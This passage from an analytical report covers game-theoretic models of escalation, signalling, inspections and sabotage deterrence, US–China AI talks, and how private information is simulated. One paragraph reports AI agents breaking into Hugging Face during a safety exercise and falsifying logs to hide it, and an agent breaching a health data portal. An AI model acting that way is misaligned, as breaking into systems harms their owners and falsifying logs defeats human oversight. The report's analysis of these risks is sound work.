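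In Sorokin and Winter's model, two sides climb a scale of escalation, and disaster strikes at a random level that neither knows in advance. If one side concedes before disaster, it gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. If disaster strikes first, both get 0. The model counts the outcome as peace whenever either side concedes in time.

Each side's type is its estimate of its own benefit. Both sides know how likely each estimate is, and both can see how far the standoff has gone and that neither has conceded. The standoff's history is therefore public, and neither side can misread a move.

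### When each side gives way

Suppose North estimates that winning is worth x. If it holds out a moment longer, South may concede, and North gains an extra x. Or disaster may strike, and North loses the 1 it could have had by conceding. North should stay as long as

x × (chance that South concedes in the next moment) > (chance of disaster in the next moment).

If x is 0.5, North holds out as long as a concession by South is more than twice as likely as disaster. If x is 0.25, the concession has to be more than four times as likely as disaster.

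Sides with low estimates therefore leave first. The longer South stays, the higher its estimate probably is, and the less likely it is to concede before disaster strikes. If all estimates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a concession by South starts out many times more likely than disaster. The ratio falls to four at the point where a side with an estimate of 0.25 would leave, and to two where a side with an estimate of 0.5 would. Adding up the risk along the way, Sorokin and Winter's rule gives a chance of

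(1 − x)e^x

that disaster has not struck by the time a side with estimate x is due to concede. For an estimate of 0.5, this is 82%, so that side accepts a risk of up to 18%.

Powell defines a state's *resolve* as the largest risk it would run if doing so guaranteed victory. With these payoffs, a side with estimate x has a resolve of x/(1 + x), which is 33% for an estimate of 0.5 and 47% for an estimate of 0.9. Yet a side with an estimate of 0.9 would stay until the total risk reached 75%. This is rational because at each moment it has already survived the earlier risk and only needs to weigh the next step.

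### Three levels of self-knowledge

Suppose both sides know only that winning is worth 0.5 on average. Each then randomizes when to concede. In equilibrium, each side is twice as likely to concede as disaster is to occur at any moment, which leaves the other side indifferent between staying and leaving. A concession by either side is therefore four times as likely as disaster, so the chance of peace is 4/5, or 0.80.

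Now suppose each side knows its own benefit exactly, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The side with the lower estimate concedes first, and the lower of two such estimates has density 2(1 − x). The chance of peace is therefore

2 ∫₀¹ (1 − x) × (1 − x)e^x dx = 4e − 10 ≈ 0.873.

In between, each side might have a rough estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If u is the share of possible estimates below a side's own, the chance of peace is

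2 ∫₀¹ (1 − u)^1.75 × e^(u/2) du ≈ 0.835.

The table shows these results and the risk of disaster that sides with different estimates accept before conceding. All the figures come from arithmetic on the formulas of Sorokin and Winter, who themselves report the first and last chances of peace.

| Each side's estimate | Chance of peace | Average payoff | Risk accepted, 25th percentile | Risk accepted, median | Risk accepted, 90th percentile |
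|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 13% | 29% | 68% |
| Anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 9% | 24% | 72% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 4% | 18% | 75% |

(In the first row, the percentiles refer to how long a side happens to hold out when it randomizes.)

With no self-knowledge, a side's average payoff equals what it would get by conceding at once, so the risk of disaster cancels out the value of possibly winning. Self-knowledge matters more when more is at stake. Sorokin and Winter find that if the benefit can range from 0 to 10, full self-knowledge raises the chance of peace from 0.286 to 0.533.

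### Why clearer estimates help and higher stakes hurt

With better private information, the sides' estimates of what they stand to gain are more spread out, but the average estimate stays the same. Sides that learn they have little to gain concede sooner, while those that learn they have a lot to gain hold out longer. The first effect is stronger because a single concession ends the standoff.

For example, winning might be worth either 0 or 1 to each side, with equal odds. When neither side knows which, both estimate 0.5 and disaster occurs 20% of the time. When each side knows its own benefit, at least one side has nothing to gain in three out of four standoffs and gives way at once. In the remaining quarter, both estimate 1 and disaster occurs a third of the time, so the overall risk is 1/12, or about 8%.

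Sorokin and Winter prove that any such spread raises both the chance of peace and each side's average payoff, as long as both sides' estimates improve in the same way. If we measure risk as accumulated hazard (minus the logarithm of the chance of avoiding disaster), the average side plans to bear 0.5 in every row of the table, so the sides don't become more cautious on average. But the average hazard accumulated by the first planned concession falls from 0.25 in the top row to 0.17 in the bottom row.

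Higher stakes make everyone hold out longer. In one example, each side's benefit changes from a single random draw between 0 and 1 to the larger of two such draws. The average benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.67, but the chance of peace falls from 0.873 to 0.805, and each side's average payoff falls from 1.155 to 1.120.

The theorem is about the average over everything that a study might find. A particular finding can still make a standoff more dangerous, as it would if North commissioned a study and learned that the weights are worth more than it thought.

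In the same model, making each step of escalation less dangerous doesn't change the chance of peace. If each step carries half the risk, both sides escalate further and end up running the same total risk. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, found a similar result for the damage a crisis causes. Sorokin and Winter accept that hotlines and better early warning may be valuable for reasons outside the model. For example, a hotline could correct a misread move, but the two sides in the model never misread moves.

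### When only one side learns more

If both sides start with the same information, a small improvement for one of them also makes peace more likely. For very small changes, the gain is exactly half what it would be if both improved. For example, if slightly better estimates on both sides would raise the chance of peace by one percentage point, the same improvement for North alone would raise it by about half a point.

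The result covers only the first improvement, because after it the two sides are no longer equally informed. Further learning by North can make peace less likely. In an example from Sorokin and Winter, South knows its own benefit exactly, and that benefit could be anything from 0 to 1. North knows so little about its own benefit that its estimate is almost always close to 0.5. The chance of peace is then about 0.99999, but it falls to 0.873 if North also learns its benefit exactly.

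Peace is almost certain at first because North gives way almost immediately. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) helps to explain why. In its model, the player that seems weaker concedes quickly, even if the difference in perceived strength is small. Greater uncertainty about a player tends to make it seem stronger. South's estimate might be close to 1, but everyone knows that North's is about 0.5, so North seems weaker and gives way.

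When North does not know its own benefit, its average payoff in the model is about 1, while South's is about 1.5. If North learns its benefit, both average about 1.15. North therefore has a good reason to study its own interests, even though doing so makes disaster much more likely.

If the two sides start out unequal, even a tiny improvement in one side's private information can lower the chance of peace. Sorokin and Winter leave open whether a large improvement for one side could make peace less likely than before when the two start out equal. Their numerical searches found no such case.

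### Learning about the rival's stakes

These results differ from the usual argument for transparency, in which rivals avoid war by learning about each other. In Sorokin and Winter's model, when North learns its own benefit, it learns nothing about South's and reveals nothing to South about what it found.

According to Powell, the risk of disaster depends on whether both sides know which of them is more resolute. If they do, the less resolute side knows that its rival will always outlast it, so it gives way before running any risk. Neither side needs to know the other's exact resolve. But knowing the rival's exact estimate isn't always enough to prevent disaster. In the first row of the table, both sides know that both estimates are 0.5, so neither is clearly the weaker one, and disaster still happens 20% of the time.

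Partial learning about a rival can also worsen a standoff. In Powell's model, if North starts out confident that South is weak, signs that South is tougher raise the risk of disaster at first, because it becomes less clear who will back down. The risk falls again once North is fairly sure that South is the tougher side. An earlier paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), also finds that reducing misperception can destabilize a crisis, though the uncertainty there is about the rival's resolve, not its moves. The effect depends on what the players believed before, as in the technology races, where learning a rival's capability could make the leader more or less careful.

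Powell cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued that the Cold War was more dangerous before the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown how far each side could push. This fits the idea that a clear balance of resolve prevents crises, but it's weak evidence because we can't separate this effect from everything else that changed over those decades by looking at a single rivalry.

### What the result assumes

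Sorokin and Winter assume that the two sides' benefits are independent, so neither side can infer anything about the other's benefit from what it learns about its own. This is a serious restriction for AI, because much of what North doesn't know about the value of the stolen weights, such as how profitable the technology will be, South doesn't know either. If North learned that the weights were very valuable, it would have to consider that South might soon hold out longer too. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about such cases.

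Both sides also know the odds of each estimate. When North's information improves, South knows how good it has become but not what North found. The result therefore doesn't cover a study that North keeps completely secret.

The game also has no new private signals arriving during the standoff. A real government that expected an intelligence assessment next week might hold out until then, and this game does not model that.

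The probabilities also depend on choosing one equilibrium among many. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, a 2023 paper, describes a continuum of equilibria in two-player wars of attrition, along with extreme ones in which one player always gives way immediately. If North and South both expected North to back down, for instance because it always had before, peace would be certain, so better estimates couldn't make it more likely.

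Sorokin and Winter narrow the possible equilibria to one by assuming a small chance that either side is a "wild" type that never concedes, then letting that chance shrink to zero. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) also finds that adding an uncompromising type leaves a single equilibrium, but only for two players. The method may therefore not single one out in a standoff between three or more governments.

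The model also leaves disaster entirely to chance. Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders must consciously choose to use nuclear weapons, and that emotions can affect that choice in ways a cost-benefit calculation would not predict. If a leader's anger grows as a standoff goes on, the risk depends on who is in charge and what the rival has done, as well as on how far the two sides have escalated.

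Finally, giving way has to end the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) in which a developer that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues' race model suggests that waiting can help, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions without losing the race. North's withdrawal from the AI race would therefore reduce the danger only if South used its lead to be more careful.

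## Why do players hide or reveal what they have done, and when are they believed?

So far, most of the gaps in the players' records arose because analysts misread a move or because chance gave a rival a type that nobody else could see. But rivals also create gaps on purpose, as North did when it trained its larger model in secret.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides and some division of what they want should leave both better off. Part of his answer is that each side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent it. Another part is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal it will later want to break.

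Suppose the governments of North and South dispute a market worth 1, and a fight would cost each of them 0.1. North thinks there is a 70% chance that South is weak and would have a 50% chance of winning, and a 30% chance that South is strong and would have a 70% chance of winning. A weak South expects 0.4 from fighting, and a strong South expects 0.6.

North could offer South 0.6, which either type would accept, and keep 0.4. If it offered 0.4 instead, a weak South would accept, leaving North with 0.6, but a strong South would fight, leaving North with 0.2 on average. The low offer is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 to North, which is more than 0.4, so North makes it. This creates a 30% chance of a fight, which North would have avoided by offering 0.6 if it had known South was strong.

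A strong South can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak South would say the same thing to get 0.6 instead of 0.4. The most convincing evidence is often the most harmful for a player to share. For example, South could prove its strength by showing North the flaw in North's networks that it plans to exploit, but North would then fix the flaw.

### Secret arming and attacks based on a guess

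Fearon assumes that states already have private information. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), show that states can create it by arming in secret before they bargain, even if they start out knowing everything about each other.

A change to the same example shows why. South now begins weak but can secretly arm and become strong, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If North expected South to be weak, it would offer 0.4, and South would do better to arm and fight, which would give it 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting the 0.1. If North expected South to be strong, it would offer 0.6, and South would do better to stay weak and accept. In equilibrium, therefore, neither side is predictable: South arms half the time, and North makes the low offer half the time. They fight whenever an armed South gets the low offer, which happens 25% of the time.

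In this example, if North could see whether South had armed, it would match its offer to what it saw and the two would no longer fight. But South would arm more often. It would do so every time, because arming would leave it with 0.5 instead of 0.4.

A rival may also attack before the secret work is finished. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study this in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), where one state tries to develop nuclear weapons and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. The second state is most tempted to attack when the programme seems close to success, but it can misjudge how close the programme is.

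Suppose North will attack if it thinks the chance that South is close to success is above 30%, and its initial estimate is 10%. Its analysts raise an alarm for 80% of projects that are close and for 10% of those that aren't. In 100 such cases, they would on average raise eight alarms for projects that are close and nine for projects that aren't. An alarm therefore raises North's estimate to 47%, and North attacks. North has interpreted its evidence correctly, but there is still a 53% chance that the project it attacked wasn't close to success.

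### When talk is enough

A message is credible if a player would gain nothing by sending it when it is false. South's claim to be strong is not credible, because a weak South gains 0.2 if North believes it. Rivals whose main aim is to avoid a race have less reason to lie.

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analyze such a case in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Almost every player in their model faces a security dilemma, but a few would arm whatever happens. Each player knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Under some conditions, if the players can't talk, the only equilibrium is one in which an arms race is certain, however rare the players who would always arm are.

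The fear spreads, starting with the most nervous players. Suppose 5% of states always arm. Another 10% will arm if there is a 5% chance that their rival will, which brings the total to 15%. If a further 20% would arm at a 15% risk, the total rises to 35%, and so on until everyone arms.

Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk can prevent an arms race driven by nervousness. If few enough players are committed to arming, there is an equilibrium with talk in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Talk separates some of the nervous players from the rest, so their nervousness no longer spreads through the whole population. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which players ignore messages and so have no reason to send useful ones.

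The credibility of cheap talk also depends on who might be lying. If an aggressive player gains from being trusted and can send the same reassuring message as a peaceful one without penalty, the message carries no information.

### Paying for reassurance

A player can make a message more credible by giving something up to send it. To fully separate honest players from dishonest ones, the sacrifice has to be smaller than what an honest player gains from being believed and larger than what a dishonest one gains. A standard example is mobilizing troops to back a threat, since a government that didn't care about the dispute would be less willing to pay for it.

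In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) add a message to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of leaders with short memories. Before both sides move, an outgoing leader can send a costly private reassurance to the new leader on the other side. Aggressive types also send it, just often enough to leave a peaceful receiver indifferent between trusting it and attacking.

With the payoffs used earlier (g = 0.5 and l = 1), a receiver needs at least a 67% chance of a peaceful move to respond peacefully. Suppose a peaceful leader has seen a hostile move, has mistrust of 50%, and can send a message that lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3. By Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's formulas, a peaceful receiver trusts this message 80% of the time. If the leader sends it in 60% of such cases, the chance that the alarm leads to conflict between two peaceful sides falls from 100% to 52%. Nobody would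 send the message if it lowered their payoff by more than 0.5.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let some messages leak, so that later leaders on both sides learn whether peace followed. A leaked success can lead everyone to expect peace from then on, and a leaked failure can lead them to expect conflict. They also argue that leaks prolong conflicts that have already begun, because receivers ignore reassurances after a leaked failure. Without leaks, a conflict in their model lasts until somebody mistakes a hostile move for a peaceful one, which takes 20 rounds on average if the error rate is 5%.

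These results need better proofs. The argument about length uses a case in which the sender gives up so little to send the message that it attacks immediately afterwards. A receiver who expected this would never respond peacefully, so nobody would give up anything to send the message. The main equilibrium also has a problem, because it requires leaders who saw a peaceful move to stay silent. Under the paper's own formula, these leaders would gain more from the message than alarmed leaders would, because they are more confident that their rival is peaceful.

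The reduction in conflict and the effect of leaks on how long conflict lasts therefore seem best treated as plausible conjectures. The danger of a permanent conflict after a public failure is better supported. Mutual attack is always an equilibrium of this game, so a public failure can start a lasting conflict if it leads both sides to expect one.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite work by Katagiri and Min on documents from the Berlin crisis, which found that elites often considered private statements more credible than public ones. They also cite Kurizaki's argument that public threats make it harder for the other side to back down, since its own audience may punish it for doing so.

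### Promises from a state that may soon be far ahead

A promise is harder to believe if the state making it may soon become much more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that gains powerful AI well before its rivals. Some people think this could give the US a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that we can know whether such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might attack to prevent it. They therefore ask how the US could convince rivals that it would leave them alone.

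One way to make a promise believable is *tying hands*, which means making the promise harmful to break later. A US president might publicly vow never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, knowing that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. Suppose that damage would be 5 and an attack would currently gain the US 3. The vow is believable today because breaking it would lose more than it gained. If powerful AI later raised the gain to 50, the vow would no longer deter an attack, so an aggressive government could make it now and wait. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. They add that American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

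They also describe a *type shift problem*. Standard signalling models assume that a state's type never changes, but governments change and power can change the people who hold it. A rival might be certain that today's leaders are peaceful but see a 30% chance that their successors will be aggressive, and proof of the current leaders' good intentions would not reduce that risk. Changing types weaken old evidence of goodwill, just as they weaken old evidence of hostility in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's trap, where this helped to end conflicts.

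Patell and Guest therefore put more hope in measures that change what the US could do or would want to do, as well as what rivals believe. The strongest, which they call *foreclosure guarantees*, would make it difficult or impossible to attack a rival's survival. Their wider list includes writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Some other measures on the list depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

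Reassurance is easier if rivals are already unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the US is about to get one, and whether the US would use it against them. If a rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it sees a 12.5% chance of disaster. If it would attack at a 10% chance or higher, the US only has to lower the third estimate from 50% to below 40%. That seems much more achievable than proving good intentions beyond doubt.

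Private companies complicate these promises, because a rival may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite a finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the game of Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise by Washington might therefore not reassure a rival that thought an American company was breaking it on the government's behalf.

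### Inspections that reveal too much

If its promises don't convince a rival, a state can allow inspections. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections create a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to show that the state is complying, but the same access may show its rival where and how to attack.

Suppose inspectors must see 60% of South's data centres to catch cheating often enough to deter it. But once North has seen 50%, it knows enough to disable the data centres in a surprise attack. No level of access works, so the two sides reach no agreement, even though both would rather not pay for an arms race. If a better inspection method let inspectors deter cheating by seeing only 40%, any level between 40% and 50% would work.

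Coe and Vaynman support their argument with evidence from Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, competition between the great powers from 1918 to 1939, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the argument is important even if it doesn't explain other arms races.

The conflict may be worse for AI. An inspector who checks what a data centre is training could learn how its security works, or something about the training method. South has already stolen North's weights once, so North would have good reason to refuse inspections. Inspectors would learn less from a device that reported only whether the training run was within an agreed limit, but both sides would have to trust the device.

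### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Another proposal relies on states being able to damage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage could keep every state from trying.

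The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can see what a project is doing. Suppose North would gain 2 from a dash for dominance and lose 4 if sabotaged. South detects 80% of dashes but raises a false alarm 10% of the time when North is holding back. A dash then raises North's risk of sabotage by 70 percentage points, an expected loss of 2.8, so North holds back. If South raised false alarms 40% of the time, a dash would add only 40 points of risk, an expected loss of 1.6. North would then dash, because holding back would no longer reduce its risk of sabotage enough to outweigh the gain of 2.

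Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), objects that states have limited visibility into each other's AI projects and that sabotage might only delay a project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argue that a huge project with many staff and large data centres is hard to hide, and that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line between acceptable and unacceptable progress.

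A large data centre seems hard to hide, but its size shows how much computing power a project has, not how close it is to a breakthrough. South would therefore face the problem that Bas and Coe describe and might attack a project that was far from success. The threat of attack also gives North a reason to disperse and conceal its work, which would make South's estimates worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize some of these dangers and suggest that rivals make their escalation steps clear to each other and build data centres away from cities.

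Researchers also disagree about whether anyone would attack at all. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and work by Burdette and colleagues among those who consider it least likely. Patell and Guest also criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for claiming that states can't trust each other with superintelligent AI, but not considering whether states could build that trust deliberately.

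### Finding out who did it

Punishing or deterring sabotage also requires knowing who was responsible. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a state with several possible attackers and imperfect evidence about which one struck. Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky study this problem in detail in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020).

Suppose North has two hostile rivals, South and East. After an attack, North's investigators name the right one 80% of the time, and North retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure. If South and East are equally likely to attack, North is 80% sure when its investigators name South, so it retaliates. But if East becomes more aggressive and is behind four attacks in five, North is only 50% sure when they name South, because they could easily have mistaken East for South. That is too unsure for North to retaliate, so South can attack without much fear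 of punishment.

One attacker's aggression therefore encourages the others. Better evidence doesn't always solve this. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves if a defender gets better at both detecting attacks and identifying the attacker, but improving only one can backfire. For example, if North learned to detect more attacks whose origin was unclear, an alarm might give it less reason to retaliate against anyone.

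A player that covertly sabotages an AI project as punishment may want to be able to deny responsibility, but the target learns nothing from a punishment that looks like a technical fault. Real faults can also be mistaken for sabotage. When one of South's data centres failed in the original example, South recorded a fault, but it might well have recorded an attack if it had believed that North was threatening its AI projects.

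AI systems can also cause incidents that no government intended. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both as examples of incidents the US and China might need to tell each other about. If the agents had broken into a Chinese system, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had sent them.

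### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Earlier talks, in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to people who were there, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. A mistrustful rival has to interpret an offer to share information, just as it would any other move.

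*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US left chip export controls out of the new proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Both governments announced an agreement a few days later, at the end of President Xi's state visit. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a dialogue on risks and benefits as well as the alert channel. The two texts are almost identical, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI".

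If it works, the channel could move an incident from one side's private history into a record that both governments share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. A government can't warn another about an incident that a company has hidden from it. Triolo also said that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A detailed alert about an escaped agent could reveal to a rival what the agent can do and how its developer lost control of it.

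The timing of a message would affect whether the other side believes it. Suppose an American agent is inside a Chinese hospital's network. If Washington warns Beijing before anyone there has noticed, and says how to remove the agent, it loses little if the intrusion was an accident but would sacrifice the attack if it wanted the attack to succeed. Once China has found the agent, either kind of government could give the same explanation and lose very little, so the explanation should persuade Beijing much less. A useful channel for such warnings would therefore have to be fast enough for a government to report an incident before fully understanding it.

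The two governments have released few details since September. In November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but no public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Neither side has said whether the channel is operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

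Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. If China later used an AI system in a way that Bessent's version rules out, the US might think China had broken a promise, and China might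 disagree.

The two militaries have been talking more often. They met for two days in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and again in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly amid disagreement within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

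The Shanghai talks are held under a 1998 agreement meant to reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The two sides saw that visit very differently, so they went about 20 months without these talks just when they had a disagreement to explain.

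## How is a private record built into a simulation?

The equations in earlier sections reduce a player's private history to a few probabilities. A simulation has to store the history itself, work out what each player learns of it, and hide the rest from that player. The usual framework for this is the *partially observable stochastic game*, which has five parts.

- The *true state* is how things stand, such as how much computing power North and South have and whether South holds a copy of North's model weights.
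- The *moves* are what each player can do in that state.
- The *transition rule* works out the next state from the current state, the players' moves and chance. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, for example, a country that builds up its forces gains 1 point of military capacity, and a country that disarms loses 1.
- The *observation rule* decides which player learns of which event, when, and with what error.
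- The *payoffs* score the results for each player.

Kartik and Nayyar write the transition and observation rules as equations. In words, they are

next state = f(state, North's move, South's move, chance)

North's signal = h(state, both sides' last moves, North's observation error).

South has its own version of the second equation, with its own error, so the two sides can see the same move differently.

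### What an observation rule has to specify

An observation rule can blur the true state or hide parts of it. Suppose North's security has three levels. South's analysts might report a level but sometimes get it wrong, or they might not be able to tell the top two levels apart. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) uses one function for both cases. The function gives players as many possible signals as there are states if the signals are only noisy, and fewer if some states look the same.

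In many models, only one piece of information is private. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) studies games in which only one player knows the state but both see every move. The uninformed player can learn the state only by watching the informed player's moves, so the informed player reveals something about the state whenever it uses its knowledge.

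*Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried, 2020) models a naval confrontation between one blue ship and three red ones in which the players' strengths are hidden. Each action adds to a running total of hostility, and everyone loses heavily if it reaches 300. If blue has a 50% chance of success against a red ship of equal strength, it has a 25% chance against one twice as strong. Strengths stay fixed, and the method updates beliefs about them by Bayes' rule as hostility rises. The game represents uncertainty about types well, but it assumes that players observe every move correctly.

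The rule also has to specify which entries are public. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) splits each player's observations into private and public parts, and a simulation can do the same by marking some log entries "public". Without the mark, North could not tell whether South had received the same report.

Designers also need to decide whether players see their payoffs. In the framework of Kovařík and colleagues, a player learns its payoff only if the observation rule includes it, just as a thief may not know what is in a stolen wallet. If a simulation shows North its score after every round, and the score drops when South steals the weights, North can detect a theft that was meant to be secret.

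### The simulation loop

A program called the *referee* holds the true state and runs the game. Its loop might look like this:

```
set up the true state
give each player its starting facts

repeat each round:
    for each new event, including the players' last moves:
        update the true state
        add the event to the true log
        for each player:
            decide whether the player learns of the event,
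                when, and with what error
            if so, write an entry and set its arrival date

    for each player:
        add the entries that have now arrived to its private log
        show it only that log and ask for a move

    when every player has chosen, turn the moves into events

work out the payoffs
```

The true log is the history, and the private logs are the private histories. The table shows how two events from the North and South example pass through the loop. The dates, delays and detection rates are invented.

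| Event in the true log | Entry in North's log | Entry in South's log |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10: South copies North's model weights. | None. North had a 20% chance of detecting the theft and missed it. | Day 10: We copied the weights of North's best model. |
| Day 17: North tightens security because its insurer asked for it. | Day 17: We met the insurer's new conditions. | Day 19: North changed its access rules on day 17. |

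When the referee next asks South for a move, South sees a theft and a security change a week apart. South may wrongly conclude that North has discovered the theft, but the referee should not write that conclusion into the log. If it did, the designer would have supplied the misunderstanding, and the simulation could not show whether players reach it themselves.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses much of this loop for a simulated AI race between language models. Moves stay sealed until every player has chosen. Ordinary code, not a language model, computes the results, and the program saves every prompt, reply and random seed. But all players see the same state, so the race has no private logs.

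### Reducing the record to one number

*Agent-based models*, in which many simulated players follow fixed rules, usually simplify the private record. A player might keep only its current estimate of the rival's strength instead of a log. Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, published in 1960, shows the effects of errors in such an estimate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarizes his equations, in which each side's arms grow with the rival's stock and the cost of its own arms limits that growth.

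Suppose North's arms change each year by

0.6 × (its estimate of South's arms) − 1 × (its own arms) + 10,

and South follows the same rule. The 0.6 is North's *reaction* to its rival, the 1 is *fatigue* from the cost of its own arms, and the 10 is a *grievance* that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If the estimates are correct, both sides stop changing when their arms reach 10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25. If both overestimate the rival by a share b, the resting level is

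10 / (1 − 0.6 × (1 + b)).

| Both sides overestimate by | Resting level |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 60% | 250 |
| 67% or more | None |

These figures are calculated from an invented example and are not estimates for any real arms race. Above 67%, each side adds more than one unit of arms for every unit the other has, and both arsenals keep growing.

The bias is harmful because it persists. If each side's errors average zero over time, the average level stays at 25. But suppose a rivalry is equally likely to have both sides always overestimate by 20% or both always underestimate by 20%. The level is then 36 or 19, with an average of about 27, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

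One side's error also affects a rival whose estimates are correct. If North overestimates South's arms by 50% and South estimates North's accurately, North settles at 41 and South at 35. South can't tell from its estimate why North has so many arms.

In this model, one side can sometimes stop a runaway race alone. If both sides overestimate by 70%, neither settles, but if North cuts its reaction from 0.6 to 0.5, North settles at about 139 and South at about 152. *Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions* (2022) finds that in a similar model of sanctions, either side can stabilize the exchange by responding less strongly, though this is not always possible if responses vary randomly.

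A modeller can represent late information in the same way, by letting each side respond to the arms its rival had some time ago. With the numbers above and accurate estimates, the delay slows the approach to 25 but doesn't prevent it. For a more complicated version of the model, *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that reaction times beyond certain critical values can make arms levels cycle instead of settling.

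Players in Richardson's model cannot misunderstand each other in the sense used here, because they form no beliefs about why a rival is arming. The model can represent biased observation, but not mistrust or beliefs about what the other side saw.

### What players see in evolutionary AI races

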